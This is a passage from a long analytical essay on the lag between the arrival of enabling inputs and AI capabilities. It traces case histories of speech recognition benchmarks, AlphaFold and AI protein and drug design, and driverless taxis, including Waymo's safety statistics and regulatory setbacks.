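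The official transcripts used for scoring also contained mistakes. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, paid a linguist to correct them, and most of the corrections involved contractions such as "I'm". Using the corrected transcripts alone lowered a later IBM system's error rate by 1.7 points, about twice the gap between the two companies' human baselines. With further changes to the scoring, that system's error rate was 2.3%, compared with 4.3% and 4.8% for the two most accurate paid transcription services.

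Faria and colleagues also tested products that anyone could buy. Microsoft's had an error rate of 4.5% and cost 3.3 cents a minute, while the two human services cost $1.25 and $2.75 a minute. So about five years after the parity claim, a customer could get roughly human accuracy on this kind of call for less than a thirtieth of the price. Google's and Amazon's were somewhat less accurate than Microsoft's.

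### Whisper and web audio

Neural networks eventually replaced the whole system. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) introduced OpenAI's Whisper, a single transformer that takes in audio and produces text without a separate acoustic model or a chain of hidden states.

OpenAI also trained Whisper on a new kind of data. It collected 680,000 hours of audio in many languages from the internet, along with existing transcripts. That is about 340 times as much speech as Microsoft used in 2016. Some of the transcripts were wrong, but *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) explains that the variety of the recordings made Whisper much better at handling noise, accents and different speaking styles. On standard tests, Whisper often did about as well as systems tuned for those tests.

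Web audio is hard to date as an input because it built up gradually. By 2012, Google had prepared 1,400 hours of YouTube audio for training, and even its deep network got 47.6% of the words in YouTube videos wrong. The transformer came 5 years before Whisper. Neither date shows when enough transcribed audio was online, or when a company could first afford to train on it.

### What is still hard

Short recordings of clear English no longer separate the best systems well. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison that covered 86 models from 26 organisations by March 2026, has separate tests for long recordings and for German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind record-breaking AI results, the leaderboard's designers included these tests in response to the saturation of short English tests.

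Conversations among several people are harder, since the system must also work out who is speaking. Microsoft's 2016 system assumed one speaker at each end of the line. When a second person joined at one end in two of the CallHome recordings, it got 37.5% and 64.7% of that person's words wrong. Researchers were still creating new benchmarks for this problem ten years later. *Omnilingual-MsASR* (2026) tests nine leading models on 297 long videos in six languages, and requires them to give each speaker's words with start and stop times.

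For accents, noisy places and less widely spoken languages, the missing input is mostly transcribed speech of the right kind. Early collections consisted largely of Americans reading aloud or talking to strangers. IBM's 2017 training set had about 1,960 hours of calls between strangers and only 15 hours of calls between friends and relatives, and its system fell much further behind people on calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's experiments are consistent with this. When Xiong and colleagues trained one of their networks on 2,000 hours instead of 300, its error rate fell by 14% on Switchboard, where it already had suitable data, and by 26% on CallHome, which tests calls between friends and relatives.

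Whisper's method helps only where people have already put transcribed recordings online. For a language with few of these, someone has to record and transcribe speech on purpose, as Texas Instruments did for American English in 1990. The chips, networks and phones already exist, so the arrival formula suggests such a collection would lead to a usable recogniser within a few years at most, far sooner than Switchboard did.

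## Case history: protein structure prediction

The lag between data and capability was even longer for protein structure prediction than for speech recognition. In 1971 biologists opened the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein shapes measured in laboratories. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network trained on that archive, predicted the shapes of most of the proteins in a blind test about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. The archive had opened 49 years earlier, but most of the other inputs arrived in the last dozen of those years.

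A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that determines what the protein does. An enzyme, for example, has a pocket that fits the molecule it works on, and many drugs work by blocking such a pocket. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape is slow. It takes months to years for a single protein, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). By then, laboratories had measured the shapes of around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions whose amino acid order was known.

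### Archives, sequences and a clue from evolution

The Protein Data Bank opened with seven structures. It held about 500 in 1990, passed 10,000 in 1999 and reached 100,000 in 2014, counting repeat measurements of the same protein. For its first two decades, it contained very little data for training a neural network.

Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested prediction methods every two years. Organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured but not yet published, so the teams cannot tune their methods to the answers. Independent assessors then compare the predicted shapes with the measurements.

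Another input came from evolution. Suppose the 12th and 80th amino acids in a chain touch in the folded protein, held together by opposite electric charges. A mutation that reverses one charge weakens the fold, and a second mutation that reverses the other restores it. Positions 12 and 80 therefore tend to change together across thousands of related organisms, so two positions that change together are probably close in space.

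Biologists had this idea by the early 1990s, but simple correlations misled them. If position 12 touches 80, and 80 touches 150, then 12 and 150 also tend to change together, even if they are far apart. Between about 2009 and 2011, researchers published statistical methods that separate the direct links from the indirect ones. These methods need many related sequences for each protein, which were becoming plentiful at the time as the price of DNA sequencing fell. Biologists also began sequencing all the DNA in samples of soil or seawater, and found huge numbers of proteins from microbes that nobody had grown in a laboratory. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later assembled one collection for AlphaFold 2 that covers 2.2 billion protein sequences.

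### The CASP scores

CASP's main score, the global distance test (GDT), runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one and calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 40% of its amino acids within 1 Å, 60% within 2 Å, 80% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å scores 70. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, informally treats a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

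From the mid-1990s to 2016, predictions improved slowly for moderately difficult proteins and stayed poor for the hardest ones, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. On the hardest proteins, which have no related protein with a measured structure to use as a model, the best team's median score was only about 40 in 2016. AlphaFold 1 reached about 59 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020, with a median of 92.4 across all the proteins in that year's contest. The proteins change each time, so small differences between years mean little, but these gains were far too large to be luck.

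Some accounts give numbers that are easy to mistake for GDT scores. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports 52.8 for AlphaFold 1 on the hardest proteins, against 36.6 for the runner-up, and *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports 244.0 for AlphaFold 2, against 92.1. These are ranking totals that add up how far a team scored above the average entry on each protein, so they measure a team's lead, not how close its predictions came to the true structures.

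Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold 2's typical error along a protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. Both figures leave out the worst-placed 5% of each protein.

### From AlphaFold 1 to AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 1 treated the problem as image recognition. DeepMind put the statistics about which positions change together into a square grid, with one cell for each pair of amino acids. A convolutional network, the same general kind as AlexNet, converted this grid into a second one that gave the likely distance between each pair. A separate program then searched for a three-dimensional shape that fitted the distances. The network worked from a statistical summary of the related sequences, so it could not recover useful information that the summary left out.

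AlphaFold 2 was a completely different model. Given a chain of amino acids, standard software first searches databases for related chains and puts them in a table, with one chain per row and matching positions in the same column. It can also fetch the measured shapes of a few related chains, called templates. Jänes and Beltrao (2024) note in *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* that removing the templates hardly affects accuracy.

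The network processes this table of sequences alongside a second table, 300 by 300, that holds its current estimate of how each pair of amino acids is related in space. The two tables pass through 48 blocks of layers. In each block, the network uses patterns among the sequences to revise the pair estimates, and those estimates affect which sequence patterns count most. Much of this relies on attention, the transformer's method of calculating how much each item in a table should influence every other item.

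The blocks also compare amino acids three at a time. If A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can be at most 11 Å apart. If the network estimates the distance from A to C as 20 Å, at least one of the three distances is wrong. The network has learned to adjust such estimates until they are consistent.

The final part of the network produces the shape. It represents each amino acid as a small rigid triangle. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and the network moves and turns them into place. The whole network then refines the result in three more passes. AlphaFold 2 also estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is, so a biologist can tell which parts to rely on.

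Known structures were mainly useful for training. DeepMind used those that the Protein Data Bank had released by the end of April 2018. One network handled every step from the sequences to the final coordinates, so training could use errors in the predicted structure to adjust all of those steps. This was impossible when a separate program did the folding. To supplement the limited supply of known structures, DeepMind used a trained version of the network to predict the structures of about 350,000 proteins for which it had only sequences. It then trained a new network on the most confident predictions mixed with measured structures, which considerably improved accuracy.

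### Which input came last

| Input | Year | Years before AlphaFold 2's test in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank opens | 1971 | 49 |
| Methods that separate direct from indirect links | 2009–11 | 9–11 |
| AlexNet shows what deep networks can do | 2012 | 8 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 3 |
| Large collections of sequences from soil, sea and other environments | 2017–18 | 2–3 |
| Google's third-generation TPU chips | 2018 | 2 |

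The chips were probably not the missing input, even though they were the last to become available. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 TPU cores for about 11 days. On chips a quarter as fast, with enough memory, the same training would have taken about six weeks, and a determined laboratory could have waited that long.

The new sequence collections are a somewhat better candidate. Jumper and colleagues reran AlphaFold 2 on the proteins from the 2020 contest without them. Leaving out either of the two largest collections lowered accuracy by less than one GDT point on average, because each largely made up for the other's absence. Leaving out both lowered it by 6.1 points. For a few proteins the drop was more than 20 points, mostly because the remaining databases held too few related sequences. AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops sharply below about 30 related sequences and improves little above 100.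 For most proteins, though, the older databases were enough.

*Starting at Go* (Rothman 2023), an essay on the Lasker Award for AlphaFold, stresses how much AlphaFold owed to decades of laboratory measurements. No network could have learned to fold proteins without them. But AlphaFold 2's rivals in 2020 had the same archive of measurements, and several also used the largest of the new sequence collections, which DeepMind had made public. Their typical errors were still about three times as large. The archive may also have been big enough to train such a model some years earlier, since OpenFold, a public reimplementation of AlphaFold 2, could still predict structures in protein families left out of its training data.

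DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 at the end of 2020 without releasing the code, and outsiders didn't know whether it ever would. David Baker's university group in Seattle built its own network, RoseTTAFold, from the ideas in the presentation. By the summer of 2021, RoseTTAFold's accuracy was approaching AlphaFold 2's. This is the best evidence that the missing input was the design of the network, because the presentation would not have helped much if the group had been short of data or computing power.

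So the last input to arrive was an algorithm, which DeepMind invented as part of the project. Its arrival therefore gave outsiders no warning before the demonstration. The latest outside idea the algorithm depended on was the transformer, which gives a lag of 3 years. That figure assumes that attention was indispensable, but it wasn't for at least one part of the network. DeepMind found that a simpler calculation could replace attention in the comparisons of three amino acids and still give highly accurate structures, although using both worked best.

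The contest's timetable also affects the lag, since a system ready in 2019 would have had to wait until 2020 for its blind test. Anyone following CASP had two years' notice from AlphaFold 1 that neural networks were suddenly working, but to foresee the 2020 result they would have had to bet on a design that didn't exist yet.

### From the contest to everyday research

DeepMind published the method and code in July 2021, less than eight months after announcing the contest result. A week later, it and the European Bioinformatics Institute released a free database of about 365,000 predicted structures. A year later, the database had more than 200 million, covering most of the proteins that biologists had catalogued. It could grow this much because predicting the structure of a chain of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one GPU.

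After decades of work, laboratories had measured the positions of 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021). AlphaFold 2 gave confident predictions for 58%. Many of the rest are in stretches that probably have no fixed shape when the protein is alone.

Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker in October 2024. By then, AlphaFold 2 had more than two million users in 190 countries, according to the prize committee. Biologists could adopt its predictions this quickly because they were free, came in a file format biologists already used, and required no approval or reorganisation. One team combined the predictions with blurry microscope images to model the human nuclear pore, a large assembly of proteins that controls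 what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus.

AlphaFold 2 was less useful for some of the questions that matter most in medicine. It gives one shape per protein, although many proteins change shape when a drug binds to them. Early tests also suggested that it couldn't predict how a mutation alters a structure. Jänes and Beltrao report that, for pairs of proteins known to bind to each other, AlphaFold 2 and similar programs predicted the contact surface correctly in 50–70% of cases. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in May 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs. At first outsiders could use it only through a website that limited what they could submit. Academics got the code six months later, for non-commercial use.

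### Designing new proteins

Protein designers work on the reverse problem, starting with a job and looking for a chain that will fold into a shape that does it. A common task is to make a binder, a small protein that sticks to a chosen target. Specialised networks such as RFdiffusion, from Baker's group, have done this since about 2022. In 2026 general-purpose language models began to do it too.

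Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, published in August, describes an experiment in which Claude models tried to design binders for 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs bound. Anthropic notes that this work has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, points out that Claude did this by running specialist programs that protein designers already use every day, including a newer version of RFdiffusion. It followed a prompt of about 30,000 tokens that explained how to run such a project, and used 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. Horsman thinks the real advance is that someone who isn't a protein designer can now direct these tools in plain language.

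OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, tests whether a language model can work out protein shapes itself by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional structures of binders for five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and picked the candidates to test. Of 322 designs tested in a laboratory, 35 bound, including at least one for each target. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) notes in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that this 10.9% rate is lower than the 19% in the original RFdiffusion paper.

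The GPT-6 models did much better when they had an existing protein to modify. They rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of 182 new versions (70%) bound. They also redesigned fragments of five antibody drugs, and 179 of 272 (66%) still bound their targets. In a computer-only test of designing proteins around a required feature, OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

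The hit rates of Claude, GPT-6.2 and RFdiffusion come from different targets, so they can't be used to rank the three. Claude's result depended on existing specialist tools, so it could follow soon after language models became good enough at running software. GPT-6.2 used such tools for only part of the work, and its first results were correspondingly weaker. General-purpose models reached laboratory-tested protein design about six years after AlphaFold 2 and about four after RFdiffusion.

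### Medicines

As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed with AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by the Japanese company Takeda. In two large trials, 69–71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on a placebo. In June it also beat a competing pill, Sotyktu, in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). The FDA should decide on approval in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

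However, zasocitinib did not depend on the release of AlphaFold 2. The American company Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, after using physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 candidates against a target that was already well known. Nimbus's head of research objects to calling it the first AI drug. Its history is more useful for measuring the later delay, because even a compound that succeeded at every stage will have taken about seven years from identification to a decision.

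Two other candidates have a stronger claim to the label. Insilico Medicine says that generative AI found both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a pill for a disease that scars the lungs. In an early trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. A trial with about 320 patients began in September 2026, and its main results are due around October 2029. Generate Biomedicines used AI to optimise an asthma antibody, GB-0895, and expects results from two large trials in late 2028 or early 2029.

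By the FDA's rough figures, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials pass all three phases. About 70% pass the first phase, 33% of those pass the second, and 25–30% of those pass the third. The three phases can take more than six years, and they start only after chemists have found a molecule and tested it in cells and animals. A project that began with an AlphaFold 2 prediction in July 2021 would have had to go exceptionally well to produce an approved drug by late 2026, so the lack of approvals is weak evidence about whether the predictions help.

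Better predictions also shorten only part of drug development. Suppose finding a molecule takes four years, and testing and approval take another eight. If AI cuts the search to one year, the total falls by a quarter, from 12 years to 9. A larger reduction would require candidates that fail less often in people. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that the few AI-discovered drugs to have reached trials have done better than usual in the first phase, which mainly tests safety, but may not keep this advantage in later phases. Verge Genomics's treatment for the nerve disease ALS, which AI helped identify, did not get past an early trial.

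## Case history: self-driving cars

In November 2007, six cars with nobody inside drove about 60 miles through the streets of a disused air force base, obeying traffic laws and giving way to other vehicles. Members of the public could first hail a driverless taxi in October 2020. That 13-year gap is much longer than the gap in speech recognition or protein structure prediction, where new systems reached users within a few years.

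### What the car has to do

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a self-driving car's lane and a cyclist is coming up behind. Many times a second, the software must detect both and work out the car's position, usually by comparing sensor data with a detailed map. It must then predict where the cyclist will be in a few seconds and decide whether to wait or pull out.

Most driverless cars combine three kinds of sensor: lidar, radar and cameras. Lidar fires pulses of laser light and times the echoes. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds has covered 60 metres, and the object is 30 metres away. Radar does the same with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it works in fog and heavy rain, and it measures an object's speed directly from the change in the echo's frequency. Cameras are cheap and show colour, so they can tell a red light from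 a green one, but software has to infer distances from their images.

### From motorways to a mock city

The early projects relied mainly on cameras. In 1987 a van built by Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich drove itself along an empty stretch of autobahn, and in 1995 the group's Mercedes covered about 1,000 miles in ordinary traffic, mostly without human help. The same year, a Carnegie Mellon University minivan crossed the United States with a computer steering for 98% of the way, while people worked the accelerator and brake. Every trip had a person ready to take over, and motorways have no junctions or pedestrians.

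DARPA then held three races for cars with nobody on board. Most of these figures come from *DARPA Urban Challenge*, Geo Week News' report from the last race.

| Year | Course | Starters | Finishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | 0 |
| 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 4 within the 10-hour limit |
| 2007 | About 60 miles of mock city streets, with traffic | 11 | 6 |

The best car in the 2004 race went about 7 miles. Velodyne, a loudspeaker maker, entered one of the teams that failed. Its president said the race had left the company unhappy with stereo cameras, and it switched to lidar. Most laser scanners of the time measured a single flat slice of the scene, but by 2007 Velodyne was selling a spinning cylinder with 64 lasers that measured a million points a second. According to the *DARPA Urban Challenge Technical Report* by a team from Texas, the sensor gave a complete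 view around the car ten times a second.

Seven of the 11 finalists in 2007 used the new sensor, and Business Wire's *Velodyne Lidar Tops Winning Urban Challenge Vehicles* (2007) reports that five of those seven finished. Of the four finalists without it, only Virginia Tech's car finished, and it used lidar from other makers. These results are weak evidence that the sensor made the difference, because so few cars competed and the best-funded teams could most easily afford the $75,000 sensor. Stanford's car carried five different laser systems, as well as radars and precise navigation equipment (Montemerlo, 2008).

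The race was easier than driving in a real city. DARPA gave the teams a digital map of the roads two days beforehand, and professionals drove the 30 other cars. There were no traffic lights or pedestrians. Even so, two of the robots bumped into each other, and officials stopped another just before it drove into a building.

### From the race to a taxi service

Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In October 2020 Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, where roads are wide and it rarely rains.

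Waymo grew slowly at first, completing its first million miles without a driver only in early 2023. It was giving 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025 (eWeek, *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*). In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). This was 50% more than a year earlier but only about 8% above the weekly peak in April 2026.

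Waymo's American rivals are much smaller. Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in Las Vegas in a vehicle without a steering wheel, and Tesla runs driverless taxis in Texas. In October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within about a week. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) compares this expansion to the whole area Tesla covers in Houston. The main Chinese services are Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide. Baidu said that Apollo Go reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, six months after Waymo did.

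Taking 250,000 rides a week as the threshold for large scale gives these lags, in years:

| Starting point | To the 2007 race | To a public driverless service (2020) | To large scale (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lidar, early 1960s | About 45 | About 60 | About 65 |
| Velodyne turns to lidar, about 2005 | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 64-laser sensor on sale, 2007 | Under 1 | 13 | 18 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | – | 8 | 13 |

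AlexNet belongs in the table because a driverless taxi, unlike the cars of 2007, has to recognise pedestrians, traffic lights and a police officer's hand signals. Neural networks became good at this kind of task only after 2012. If they were the last input to arrive, the lag to a public service was still long, at 8 years, so something besides better recognition was probably missing too.

Driverless taxis are also a long way from widespread use. Waymo had driven 96 million miles without a driver by June 2025 (Tangermann, *New Data Shows Waymos Are So Safe That It’s Almost Comical*), and the company puts the total at 271.3 million a year later. The 175 million miles it added in that year are about one in every 18,000 miles that Americans drive annually.

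### Rare events

Self-driving cars have to be more reliable than speech recognisers, which are useful even if they get one word in 20 wrong. A car that fails at one junction in 20 is not useful, so developers had to deal with very rare situations.

Suppose the software mishandles a certain layout of roadworks, and a car encounters that layout once every 100,000 miles. A typical American driver would encounter it about once in eight years. Google's test cars drove themselves about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, so they would have encountered it about 13 times. Waymo's fleet, which drives over 4 million miles a week, would encounter it over 40 times a week. There are many such situations, and engineers may not think of one until a car encounters it. A large fleet finds them quickly, but a company can't responsibly run a large driverless fleet until it has dealt with most of them.

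Simulation helps because engineers can replay a rare event thousands of times with small changes. It works less well for events nobody has thought to simulate.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Even a perfect driverless car would have been hard to prove safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers cause few deaths per mile, with 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles in 2013.

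The simplest case is a fleet that never kills anyone. If the true death rate is F per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, this chance must be no more than 5% at the human rate, which gives:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F)

With F = 1.09 ÷ 100,000,000, n is about 275 million miles, or roughly 3 ÷ F. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles.

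It takes much longer to show that a fleet is somewhat better than people when it does have fatal crashes. If h is the human death rate and r is the fleet's, the distance is roughly:

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (h − r))²

The two constants come from the bell curve. They limit the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer to 5% and give an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If r is 20% below h, the fleet must drive about 11 billion miles to show it. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles to show.

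| What the test is meant to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| 20% better than people | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The estimate in years depends heavily on the assumption of 100 cars. One objection, from a post on an engineers' mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, is that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The objection is fair, but a larger fleet would reduce only the time needed, not the miles. A regulator would also have to let 100,000 cars onto the road before anyone knew how safe they were.

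*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the bell curve is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This matters if driverless cars are far safer than people, because then there are few deaths to count. Over 580 million miles, human drivers would cause about 6.3 deaths on average, and a fleet with 80% fewer deaths per mile would cause about 1.3. The fleet would have two deaths or fewer 87% of the time, while drivers of human ability would do that well only 5% of the time. So 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that the fleet is safer than human drivers. That is about a twentieth of the distance needed to show a 20% improvement.

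Waymo has driven about half that far. It says it still can't draw statistical conclusions about deaths, but it has much more data on injuries. In its first million driverless miles, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough for a police report. Human drivers average about three over that distance, so the difference could easily have been luck. By 7.1 million miles, the rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% below the human rate, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which summarises earlier comparisons. By June 2026, Waymo counted 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58).

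These are Waymo's own comparisons, although journals have reviewed the method and anyone can download the data. They adjust for where in each city the cars drive most, but they leave out freeways, and the five cities get hardly any snow. According to Quartz (2026), the cars also use only roads that Waymo has already mapped. The benefit varies by type of crash. Injury crashes at junctions fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%.

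Waymo could not have had this evidence before it launched, because the evidence had to come from driving without a driver. Kalra and Paddock had foreseen this problem and recommended small public trials under rules that change as evidence comes in. This is roughly what happened. Waymo started in one easy place and expanded as its record improved, which explains much of its slow growth between 2020 and 2023.

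### Lidar prices and remote staff

Velodyne's 2007 lidar sensor cost $75,000, more than most cars. Ibeo, a German competitor, told Geo Week News that a large order from a carmaker could bring its price down to €200 by 2010–2012. The large orders didn't come in time. Hesai, a Chinese manufacturer, announced a lidar priced under $200 for 2025, more than a decade after Ibeo's target. A fall from $75,000 to $200 over 18 years means the price halved about every two years. The comparison is rough, since Hesai's sensor covers only the view ahead and a taxi needs several.

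Lidar's price probably delayed driverless taxis less than it delayed private cars with lidar. At the 2007 price of $75,000, a sensor would have added about 38 cents a mile to a taxi that drove 200,000 miles before it wore out. A driver who earns $20 an hour and averages 15 miles an hour costs $1.33 a mile, so replacing the driver could have paid for the sensor. A family that drives its own car 12,000 miles a year has no driver's wages to save.

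Waymo also pays remote workers to help its cars. When the software can't interpret a situation, it can request information from one of them, though the car still does the driving. Hubbard counts 161,824 such requests in California between July and September 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the number of requests grew with the fleet.

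Remote help let Waymo launch a public service before its software could handle everything alone. It also makes growth more expensive, especially since 47.9% of the miles in that quarter were driven without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars into new areas.

### Permits and the Cruise accident

Waymo launched the first service in Arizona in 2020. The state required very little, so permits don't explain why the launch took that long. Permits mattered more in California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles licenses the cars and the Public Utilities Commission licenses the taxi service. The commission didn't let Waymo and its rival Cruise, which General Motors owned, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour until August 2023.

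On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Hardly anyone would have thought to test for this sequence. Three weeks later the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits and said the company had not shown it the part of the video showing the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

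The accident destroyed Cruise, though the company's handling of the regulators did at least as much damage as the crash. It did not stop self-driving cars in general. Waymo kept its permits, and its weekly rides grew 25-fold between May 2023 and April 2025, a period that includes the accident.

Waymo's own trouble came on freeways, where it began offering public rides only in November 2025, five years after its first driverless service. It stopped them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) mentions a recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles in June. Freeway rides returned gradually from the end of July. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic. California banned the company from its freeways the following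 week, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). City rides continued.

Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the November incidents and that the cars hit nothing. The regulator was judging a particular weakness that had come back after a recall, and a low average crash rate doesn't rule out such a weakness. Waymo's published comparisons cover only city streets, so they couldn't have settled the question either.

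Many federal safety standards assume a human driver, which affects vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. American carmakers certify for themselves that a design meets the standards. They can also ask for an exemption, which covers only 2,500 vehicles a year, according to an older RAND paper. Tesla instead certified that its two-seat Cybercab meets the standards. The federal regulator sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had done so, with answers due by 30 October 2026, as 苏 (2026) reports in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*.

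### Did the cars need lidar at all?

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has long argued that self-driving cars don't need lidar. He reasons that people drive with their eyes, so cameras with good enough software should be able to drive too. Cameras are also cheap enough to put in every car Tesla sells, which gives the company far more driving data than a fleet of taxis could collect. Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in 2021.

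The case for lidar is that it measures distance directly, even in the dark. If a network misjudges how far away an unfamiliar object is, lidar can still detect that something is there. With cameras alone, the software has no independent check, and it has the fewest training examples of the rare events that matter most.

Tesla's system has spread quickly as a driver's aid, with 1.74 million subscribers in September 2026. But subscribers must watch the road and be ready to take over, so their miles are weak evidence of how the cars would do alone. Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car. The fleet there did not appear to be running without supervision until August 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla had passed a million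 unsupervised miles by 3 September, about three and a half years after Waymo did. By the end of that month it had nearly two million, less than 1% of Waymo's total.

In July, Tesla said that its cars had driven 380,000 miles with no notable incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). That is too few miles to judge the system, because at the injury rate Kalra and Paddock give, an average American driver would have about a 75% chance of covering the same distance without a reported injury.

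The crashes since then don't settle the question either. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers the Cybercabs' first two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of the eight crashes happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 kilometres an hour, and that the two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter article, argues that crashes have grown faster than miles driven, and questions how independent the taxis are when remote operators have had to step in.

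So far, every driverless service that has reached a large scale has used lidar, while Tesla has shown on a small scale that a camera-only car can carry passengers without a driver. Both could be true even if lidar isn't indispensable. In 2007 no software could reliably work out distances from camera images in city traffic, and lidar made up for that. Neural networks have since closed much of the gap. If Tesla's cars eventually match Waymo's safety record, lidar will have brought driverless taxis forward by some years without having been necessary for them.

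## Experiments that change one input at a time

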